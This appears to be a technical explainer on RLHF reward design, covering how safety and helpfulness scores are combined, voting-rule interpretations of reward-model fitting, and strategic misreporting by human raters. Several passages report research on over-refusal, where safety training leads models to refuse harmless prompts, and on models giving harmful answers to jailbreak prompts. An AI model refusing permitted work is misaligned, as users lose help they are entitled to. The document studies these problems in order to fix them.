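Helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ each run from 0 to 1. An answer that severely violates OpenAI's content policy has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline violations get values of $s$ between 0 and 1. In the medicine example, the full answer gets a reward of 0.1, the careful answer 0.27 and the refusal 0.1.

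Multiplying helpfulness by safety makes extra helpfulness worth less when safety is low. When safety is 1, raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, but when safety is 0.1, it adds only 0.05. Higher helpfulness can still offset lower safety unless safety is zero. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets the same reward as one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

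Yuan and colleagues compared this method with the older practice of training a model either to comply or to refuse. They trained one model with each method, keeping the two otherwise matched, and outside reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than those of o3, an earlier refusal-trained model, though these two models differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or severe harm, against 42.7% of o3's.

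The matched pair of models is good evidence for the whole training method, but much weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores in particular, because neither model was trained on their weighted sum.

### Bending the scores before adding them

A developer can also keep the sum and change what goes into it. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, have two complaints about plain addition. It lets several mildly good scores hide one terrible score, and it keeps paying for improvements in attributes that are already good enough. They borrow a fix from economics, where the first piece of bread is worth far more to a hungry person than the tenth. Each attribute gets a threshold $\tau$, and the score $r$ becomes

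$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r - \tau + 1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the curve flattens above the threshold, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls below the threshold. When $\gamma = 1$, the part above the threshold becomes $\ln(r - \tau + 1)$.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues settled on $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = 0$, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0.5. Without the transformation, the totals are 2 and 1.5, so the more harmful answer scores higher. The transformation changes −3 to −6 and 0.5 to 0.41. The totals become −1 and 1.41, so the safer answer scores higher.

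They trained one 2B-parameter model on the bent reward and another on the plain sum, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had a larger model compare the answers. On harmlessness, the larger model rated 55% of pairs as ties, and the bent-reward model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness the two were about even, with the bent-reward model winning 52% of the pairs that weren't ties.

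Removing the steeper penalty from the curve made the model dodge questions so often that it won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons. With only the flattening removed, it still won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. So much of the benefit came from counting bad harmlessness scores double. The main comparison doesn't establish whether a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness would have done as well, because the sum it tested weighted both attributes equally.

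### From the average to the worst score

Averages, products and worst scores belong to one family, the power means. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use it to combine attributes:

$$R(y) = \left(\sum_k \alpha_k\, r_k(y)^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

Here $r_k$ is the score on attribute $k$ and the weights $\alpha_k$ sum to 1. At $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which with equal weights ranks answers exactly as the product does. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. With equal weights, the medicine answers score as follows:

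| Rule | Full answer (1.0, 0.1) | Careful answer (0.45, 0.6) | Refusal (0.1, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean ($p \to 0$) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Worst score ($p \to -\infty$) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The careful answer's score barely changes, while the two lopsided answers lose most of theirs. Other formulas cover the same range, including one in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) that a single parameter shifts from the weighted sum to the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

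All these rules except the sum need scores with a real zero, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one. Suppose one answer scores 1 and 5 on two attributes and another scores 2 and 2.2. The first has the higher product, 5 against 4.4. Adding 10 to every score on the second attribute doesn't change the comparisons the scores predict, but it gives the second answer the higher product, 24.4 against 15. The first answer still has the higher sum. Xiong and Singh avoid this problem by assuming a baseline policy whose average score on each attribute is known. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid it more directly, as long as raters agree on what the bottom of the scale means.

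A zero on one attribute can also affect the combined reward too much. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper on systems that rank items in lists, combines scores with a weighted geometric mean but first sets a small positive minimum for each score, so that one low score cannot reduce the whole reward to zero.

### Putting the scores on a common footing

Some failures of weighted sums come from the scale of the scores. If safety scores barely differ between answers while helpfulness scores vary a lot, the more helpful answer nearly always gets the higher total, even with equal weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into code, gives this as the reason to normalise each reward separately before adding them.

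The method comes from Nvidia, where Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, examined a common training procedure called GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and measures how many standard deviations each total lies from the group's average. Take two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, their training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other passes both, the signals are exactly the same, so passing the extra test earns nothing. GDPO standardises each reward before adding:

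$$A(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's average and standard deviation on reward $k$. Now the answer that passes one test gets +0.71 and the answer that passes both gets +1.41.

Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools correctly in a fixed format. For a 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and the rate of correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. In maths, they rewarded correct answers and answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On AIME's hard competition problems, a 7B model got 50.2% right when trained with GRPO and 53.1% when trained with GDPO.

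In the maths experiments, length was much easier to learn than correctness, so the models learned it first at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers went up from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. This limit also made the effect of changing the length weight steadier. The same method would be harder to apply to harmlessness, because a program can check whether a maths answer is right but nobody has such a check for harmlessness.

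Normalising within a group can also undo a limit. Safety scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 normalise to the same values as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because normalising keeps only each score's relative position in the group. A developer who wants a floor on safety has to apply it to the raw scores.

### What the adders reply

Each of these limits contains a number that somebody has to choose: Meta's 0.15, the cap $d$, the threshold $\tau$, the exponent $p$, or the point on a rating scale that counts as zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose theirs by trying a small set of values and left better methods to future work. A defender of weighted sums can fairly say that a weight at least makes the trade explicit, while under a threshold an answer just above the line is fine and one just below is unacceptable.

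Safety limits can also encourage refusals, because a refusal satisfies almost any limit, including one that a policy would otherwise struggle to meet. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts, and newer methods that teach models to reason about a user's intent only partly fix this. OpenAI's helpfulness score addresses the problem by also rewarding a clear explanation of why the model won't comply and a useful safer alternative, so a good refusal scores well above a bare one.

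A sum can include the same kind of correction. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, adds terms for safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When safety and over-refusal had roughly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made safety's weight much larger. Their safety score is either 0 or 1, and the other terms are also bounded. If safety's weight exceeds the total of the others, no unsafe answer can outscore a safe one, and the sum acts as a hard limit. The choice between a sum and a hard limit therefore matters most when safety is scored by degree.

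*SafeCap* (2026), also on models that handle images and text, is one of the few direct comparisons of reward shapes. It tested a weighted difference of usefulness and risk, a penalty on risk above a set level, and its own reward. The model trained with the weighted difference was less useful than the one trained with SafeCap's own reward and refused more often on safety tests, for example 63.4% against 55.2% on one of them. Both models refused less than 2% of the time on general benchmarks, so the extra refusals fell almost entirely on the safety tests, where they may account for part of the weighted difference's safety gain. The thresholded penalty gave a smaller safety gain and also reduced usefulness somewhat. The comparison is short and omits the coefficients.

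### What a limit does to a misreport

The more heavily a rule penalizes low scores, the more one low report can change the result. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and all three raters give it 0.9 for safety. If one of them reports 0 instead, the average safety score drops to 0.6. The equal-weight average of helpfulness and safety then falls from 0.85 to 0.70, the lower of the two scores falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and their product falls from 0.72 to 0.48. If the developer requires an average safety score of at least 0.7, the answer now fails. If the developer uses the lowest rater's score instead of the average, any one rater can veto an answer, and with separate floors on ten attributes, that rater could do so by giving a low score on any of the ten.

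Limits protect fairly well against false praise, though poorly against false alarms. When only the lowest attribute counts, raising the score on any other attribute changes nothing, so a rater who wants an answer to win has to inflate the score on its weakest point.

A cap on average harm spreads the effect of false labels further. If enough raters label harmless answers harmful, the cost model learns to assign higher costs to such answers, which raises the average cost and therefore $\lambda$. The policy then becomes more cautious on every prompt, including those whose answers every rater labeled honestly.

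A developer faces the same choice when combining the preferences of different groups of people instead of different attributes. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared averaging across groups with following only the worst-served group. Averaging neglected the worst-served group, while following that group alone lowered overall alignment. Giving neglected groups more weight without ignoring the rest improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% over averaging. But they took each group's opinions from a predictive model trained on survey data, so no group could gain weight by pretending to be badly served.

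A developer who sees a single 0 among an answer's safety scores cannot tell from the score alone whether the rater misreported to get the answer rejected or was the only one to notice that it contains a lethal dose.

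## The case for treating the reward model as a voting rule

A developer can check whether an answer contains a lethal dose, but no check settles how much risk of misuse is worth accepting for a fuller answer about medicine. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard method of fitting a reward model loses its usual justification when raters disagree about such value judgments. The model still has to give each answer one score, so fitting it resolves the disagreement by some rule.

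Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and its literature describes many voting rules and their faults. Researchers who apply it to reward models regard fitting a model to raters' judgments as applying a voting rule that nobody chose.

### Bradley–Terry fitting as a Borda count

The rule turns out to be an old one. The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every rival that a voter places below it. For $m$ answers to one prompt, the same idea gives each answer its average share of support against the others:

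$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

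The argument is short. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry probability at a score gap of $t$. For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - P(a \succ b)$, the predicted share minus the real one. At the minimum these slopes add up to zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_b \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The right side is $m$ times the Borda score of $a$. The left side is $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same function for every answer and increases with $t$. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fit can mispredict individual pairs as long as each answer's total is correct.

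Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three abstract options, and the medicine answers fit it well. Ten raters rank a full answer, a careful answer and a refusal:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Full | Careful | Refusal |
| 3 | Careful | Refusal | Full |
| 1 | Refusal | Careful | Full |

The careful answer gets 13 points, the full answer 12 and the refusal 5. The fitted rewards are in the same order, at about 1.17, 1.03 and 0. Yet six of the ten raters prefer the full answer to the careful one, and the fitted rewards predict that only 46% would.

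Averaging ratings would also have picked the full answer. In the original example, the six raters value the full answer at 10 and the other four value it at 0. Nine raters value the careful answer at 3 and one values it at 1. All ten value the refusal at 2. The full answer therefore averages 6, the careful answer 2.8 and the refusal 2.

Someone worried about lethal doses may prefer the Borda result. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. A developer could reasonably want Borda for medical questions and not for poetry, but the standard fit applies it to both.

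The choice of rule matters less when disagreement is just noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fit ranks answers by their average value if the raters' deviations from that average follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. In the medicine example, the deviations are distributed very differently for the two answers, because the raters agree completely about the refusal but disagree widely about the full answer.

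### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

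The attribute being judged can be hidden too. When Anthropic pooled its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it trained the preference model on which answer had won but not on which attribute the rater had judged. In such a fit the attributes are the voters, and each gets one vote per comparison made on it.

Suppose a share $h$ of the comparisons between the three medicine answers concerns helpfulness, which puts the full answer first and the refusal last. The rest concern harmlessness, which reverses the order. If we add up the shares of comparisons each answer wins against the other two, the full answer scores $2h$, the refusal $2(1-h)$ and the careful answer 1. The full answer wins if $h$ is more than half, the refusal wins if it is less, and the careful answer can at best tie. The result is the same whether the full answer is slightly riskier than the careful one or could kill someone,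 because a comparison records only the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's data with a seven-billion-parameter model. In the original data, a reward model can often predict from the prompt which attribute was rated, because most harmlessness prompts are meant to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts are not. To remove that clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite attribute. They then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into harmful output. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

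A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of the pairs. Training only on harmlessness reduced this to 3.7%, but that model was useless for judging helpfulness. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of the pairs. The relabelling probably makes this figure higher than it would be with ordinary pooling, where the prompt often reveals the attribute.

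Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution is wide when the two attributes conflict, and a cautious developer can score every answer by the low end of its distribution. With the first percentile as the score, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. They tested how the reward models ranked answers but did not train a policy on them.

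### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers fit the reward model only to the majority's choice on each pair, which changes the voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that this implements a rule A. H. Copeland described in 1951, which scores each answer by the number of rivals it beats by majority.

In the medicine example, the full answer beats both rivals by six votes to four, and the careful answer beats the refusal by nine to one. The Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the full answer wins. One preprocessing step changes the resulting model, even though the ten raters and their opinions are the same. The careful answer loses its advantage because Copeland's rule counts a six-to-four win as much as a nine-to-one win.

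Xiao and colleagues offer this as a defence of current practice. Usually only one rater judges each pair, so every label is already all or nothing, and the fit gives the highest score to the answer that beats every rival, if one exists. But the majority in each contest is then a single person. If a randomly chosen rater judges each of the three medicine pairs, the full answer wins both of its contests 36% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6$), and so does the careful answer ($0.4 \times 0.9$). In another 24% of cases the choices form a cycle and no answer wins both. A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so it probably averages one-rater labels on similar pairs and recovers the shares of support that lead to the Borda result.

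### Requirements a rule can fail

Once the rule has a name, a developer can test it against stated requirements, which voting theorists call axioms. For example, an answer that beats every rival by majority should come first. Copeland's rule satisfies this axiom, but the Borda count fails it in the medicine example.

Another requirement is that near-copies of an answer should not change which kind of answer wins. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, think this is important for chatbots, whose sampled answers often resemble each other, and note that the Borda count badly violates it. Suppose the developer adds two lightly reworded copies of the careful answer, and raters split evenly among the versions. The full answer now earns 24 points and each version of the careful answer 23, so the careful answer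 loses, although it won before the copies were added. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives answers in crowded regions less weight in the loss, but someone has to decide how similar answers must be to count as crowded.

No voting rule satisfies every requirement that sounds reasonable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule ranks three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options only by how voters rank those two, then it always follows one particular voter. Developers therefore have to give up at least one requirement, and which one they give up affects the results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ballots for which three well-known rules pick three different winners. They propose asking several raters to rank the same answers, combining the rankings with a rule the developer has chosen, and then fitting the reward model.

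### When every rater agrees and the reward model does not

Unanimity requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the first scores higher. It is the hardest requirement to dispute. The Borda count satisfies it, because any rater who ranks the second answer above some third answer must also rank the first above the third.

Ge and colleagues proved that the standard fit can violate unanimity when the reward model has limited freedom. They studied linear reward models, in which a fixed language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights.

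A small version of their construction uses four raters and four answers with two features each. Three raters weight the features 1 and 3, and the fourth weights them −1 and 0.

| Answer | Features | Score from three raters | Score from the fourth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.39 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.85 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.008 |

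All four raters prefer D to C, but the Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons ranks D below C, with weights of about 0.54 and 0.31. The fourth rater disagrees with the others about A and B, which keeps the weights from growing large. With the weights limited in this way, their direction depends mostly on the pairs whose features differ a lot, and the comparison between C and D has little effect.

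This failure is slight, since the same fit ranks D above C if D sits ten times further from C, at (−0.2, 0.1). The proof by Ge and colleagues covers a wide family of loss functions besides Bradley–Terry, but it also relies on nearly identical answers, so it gives little reason to expect reversals between answers that differ clearly. Majority labels don't solve the problem, because with linear rewards every rule that uses only the direction of each majority breaks unanimity for some set of raters. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score that the features allow, while keeping every unanimous pair in order.

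A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference, and so can small neural networks with one hidden layer. The proofs again use nearly identical answers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of larger networks, including transformers of fixed size.

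They did find that the fit respects unanimity for linear rewards if the compared answers differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and always by the same distance. A developer can easily rescale the distances, but covering all directions evenly may require collecting new comparisons.

Hollender and Kraiczy also treat attributes, rather than people, as the voters. Unanimity is rare among many raters but common among two or three attributes. In this setting, the failure means that an answer can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

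Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, a paper from October, put a price on unanimity in a different way. They leave the data alone and give each answer a private correction $\varepsilon_y$ on top of its linear reward:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

$x_y$ is the answer's list of features and $\theta$ is the weights. The method minimizes the total correction needed to put every unanimous pair in the right order by a margin of at least $\eta$, along with as many majority preferences as are mutually consistent. For $m$ answers, the total never needs to exceed about $\eta m^2/4$, and in some cases it must reach half of that.

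Their test used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. With 2,000 statements and a margin of 0.00001, the corrections could total at most 10, but they added up to only about 0.002. A correction exists only for an answer that raters have already judged, so new answers are scored by the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for the pairs it gets wrong. Without any corrections, its linear reward reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences, compared with 2.24% and 22.71% for an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. These reversals were counted on the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how well the reward orders unseen answers.

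### The incentive to exaggerate

If the fit is a Borda count, raters have the same motive to lie as voters under that rule. In the medicine example, six of the ten raters prefer the full answer, but the careful one wins. If two of the six falsely report that they prefer the refusal to the careful answer, the careful answer drops from 13 points to 11, and the full answer wins with 12. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this kind of incentive as a weakness of RLHF.

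Misreporting is simpler with ratings. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. An honest report makes the average 5. Reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the rater thinks is right. Exaggerating is therefore the natural strategy when ratings are averaged. If the developer instead uses the median, which is the middle report, the result is 6 whether or not the rater lies.

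Conitzer and colleagues add that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a false vote. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings, where voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the options that can win always wins, or in some situation a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

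The theorem assumes that voters can hold any ranking of the outcomes, so it does not apply to the median when raters' preferences are restricted. For example, a rater who wants the final score as close to 3 as possible cannot prefer a 9 to a 6.

The theorem also doesn't show how often a rater would benefit from lying, or by how much. It concerns rules that choose one winner from complete rankings, and researchers disagree about whether fitting a reward model is similar enough for the comparison to hold. Conitzer and colleagues accept that raters may have less reason to lie if they don't know the rule or the other raters' reports, but they would not rely on this, just as engineers do not rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure.

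## How misreporting is modelled

In the medical example, rater 3 scored the full answer four points higher than the careful answer, but the careful answer still had the higher average, 15 to 14.67. If rater 3 had given the careful answer 4 for helpfulness instead of an honest 6, its average would have dropped to 14.33 and the full answer would have won. With these averages as the reward, $\beta = 5$, and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, that one false score would reduce how often the trained model gives the careful answer from 84% to 16%.

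Researchers who treat ratings as measurements treat a misreported rating as an error. Others treat it as a strategic choice, using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when people lie for their own benefit. They describe what each rater wants with a formula, called a utility function, and work out which report serves that rater best. They then judge a rule for combining ratings by the results it gives when every rater reports that way.

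The other raters can misreport too. If rater 2 expects rater 3's lie and marks the full answer 0 for harmlessness instead of 5, the full answer's average falls to 13 and the careful answer wins again. If all three then push every mark to the end of its scale, raters 1 and 2 give the careful answer 20 and the full answer 0, rater 3 does the opposite, and the careful answer wins by 13.33 to 6.67. The ratings now show only how many raters prefer each answer, so the developer has lost the main information that ratings add to comparisons, which is how strongly each rater prefers it.

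### What a rater might want

The best misreport depends on the rater's motive. Marking the careful answer 4 makes sense for a rater who wants the full answer to win. But if rater 3 only wanted the careful answer's published helpfulness score to match their own view of 6, their best report would be 5. The honest marks of 6, 7 and 6 average 6.33, and changing rater 3's mark to 5 brings the average to exactly 6. A 4 would lower it to 5.67, which is as far from 6 as the honest average. Reporting 5 would tie the two answers at 14.67 rather than make the full answer win.

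Researchers have formalised at least five motives for misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues formalised the one about published scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) each add another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) covers raters who care mainly about their pay.

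| What the rater wants | Model | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Each published score near their own | Conitzer and colleagues | A rating other than the one they think the answer deserves |
| The pooled opinion near their own | Park and colleagues | A false split of probability between the answers |
| Influence on the estimated reward | Hao and Duan | A false probability that one answer is better |
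| A trained policy that is good by their own standard | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Comparisons made as if they had different values |
| Pay for little effort | *How Humans Help LLMs* | A coin flip in place of a judgement |

Park and colleagues have raters divide probability between the answers instead of picking one. One of their pooling rules takes the lowest probability that any rater gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one rater truthfully gives two answers 0.6 and 0.4, and every other rater gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is 1/3 and 2/3. If the first rater instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the pooled opinion becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that rater believes.

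The lie works whether there are three other raters or three thousand. It is also moderate, because a report of 1 to 0 would move the pooled opinion to 1 to 0, which is further from the rater's real view than the result of an honest report. A developer who looked only for extreme reports could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

Hao and Duan consider raters who return round after round, perhaps weekly. Each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of the reports. Customers' experience later reveals which answer was better. Each rater wants the largest possible total weight over all the rounds. This is a strange kind of influence, because the rater doesn't mind which way the average goes. The set-up also relies on customers to settle which answer was better, which is easier to imagine for a summary than for a judgement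 about acceptable risk. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) uses a very similar game, in which workers may want payment as well as influence.

Whether a rule is safe from misreporting depends on which of these motives raters have. Raters who only want the median closer to their own score gain nothing by exaggerating. But Hao and Duan prove that the median is not truthful in their model, where raters want the developer to pick their report. These raters abandon their own opinions and converge on a common number, which may not match anyone's real view.

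Rater 3 can also change the result by misreporting when the developer takes the median on each attribute and adds the two. With honest ratings, the careful answer wins by 15 to 14. To reverse this, Rater 3 only has to mark the careful answer's harmlessness as 7 instead of 9. Its median harmlessness then drops from 9 to 7, and the full answer wins by 14 to 13.

### A stake in the trained policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues object to the kind of motive Hao and Duan give raters, because people care more about what the trained model does than about an intermediate estimate of their preferences. Their own model therefore assumes that each rater cares about the resulting policy.

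There are $k$ raters, and a known function $\phi$ turns each prompt $s$ and answer $a$ into a list of features. Rater $i$ has a private list of weights $\theta_i$, and the answer is worth this much to them:

$$r_i(s,a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

This is the kind of linear reward that Ge and colleagues studied, except that each rater has their own reward. The developer gives each rater a fixed set of comparisons. An honest rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own rewards as the scores. A strategic rater picks false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and makes every choice as an honest rater with those weights would.

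What the rater gets from a policy $\pi$ is the average value, by their true weights, of the answers it gives:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[r_i(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

Social welfare is the average of $J_i$ over the raters. The developer wants the policy that maximizes it, assuming the raters represent the people the model will serve.

Write $D_i^*$ for rater $i$'s honest comparisons, $\tilde D_i$ for comparisons made with false weights, $D_{-i}$ for everybody else's, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that a training method produces from the data. The method is strategyproof if

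$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\right]$$

for every rater, every false list of weights and everything the other raters might submit. The expectation averages over the chance element in the rater's own choices. In words, honesty is always at least as good for the rater as pretending, judged by the rater's real values.

The approximate version lets the right side exceed the left by at most a stated amount $\varepsilon$. Researchers who train neural networks to design auctions track the same quantity, the most a participant could gain by lying, and call it regret. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that a computer search for the best lie can miss it, making a rule look safer than it is.

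The model defines a lie as a false list of weights rather than a false label because Bradley–Terry choices are noisy, and an honest rater sometimes picks the answer they value less. If raters could flip individual labels afterwards, a rater who reversed such a slip would count as a manipulator even though they had made the data more accurate. But the definition also narrows the lies that a guarantee covers. It requires a lying rater to use the same false weights for every pair, whereas a real rater could answer honestly about everything except a single medicine.

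### Two raters and two answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two features in which a rater gains by misreporting. Rater 1's weights are (1, 0) and rater 2's are (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). The developer has enough comparisons to learn each rater's reported weights exactly, and trains the policy to give the answer with the higher average reward across the two raters.

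| | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Average when both are honest** | **1/2** | **3/8** |
| Rater 1, claimed weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Average after the lie** | **1/4** | **3/8** |

Honest reports lead to $a$, which is worth 1/2 to each rater. If rater 1 claims the weights (1, −1), the policy gives $b$. Rater 1 then gets 3/4, rater 2 gets nothing, and true social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

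Kleine Buening and colleagues don't say what the two features stand for. Reading them as helpfulness and harmlessness is an interpretation, and the features in a real reward model are usually numbers from inside a language model with no such names. On that reading, rater 1 cares only about helpfulness and rater 2 only about harmlessness, $a$ is a balanced answer, and $b$ is more helpful but has no harmlessness at all. Rater 1 gets $b$ chosen by pretending to dislike harmlessness, and loses nothing by doing so because rater 1 is indifferent to it. The two raters' reported weights then add up to (1, 0), which are rater 1's own weights, so the policy serves rater 1 alone. A milder pretence would also work, since any claimed weight on harmlessness below −1/2 makes $b$ win.

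The lie would be hard to see in the data, because rater 1 already prefers $b$ to $a$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, rater 1 picks $b$ in 56% of comparisons when honest and 68% when lying.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy to suit the worst-off rater. If rater 2 instead has the weights (1/2, 1/2), honest reports again lead to $a$, which is worth 1/2 to each rater, while $b$ is worth only 3/8 to rater 2. When rater 1 lies, rater 1 appears to get 0 from $a$, so the worst-off rater appears to do better under $b$, and the policy gives $b$.

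### How much damage one rater can do

In the two-rater example, the lie reduces social welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a lie can eliminate nearly all of it. They examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method that estimates each rater's weights separately and picks the policy with the highest combined value under cautious estimates.

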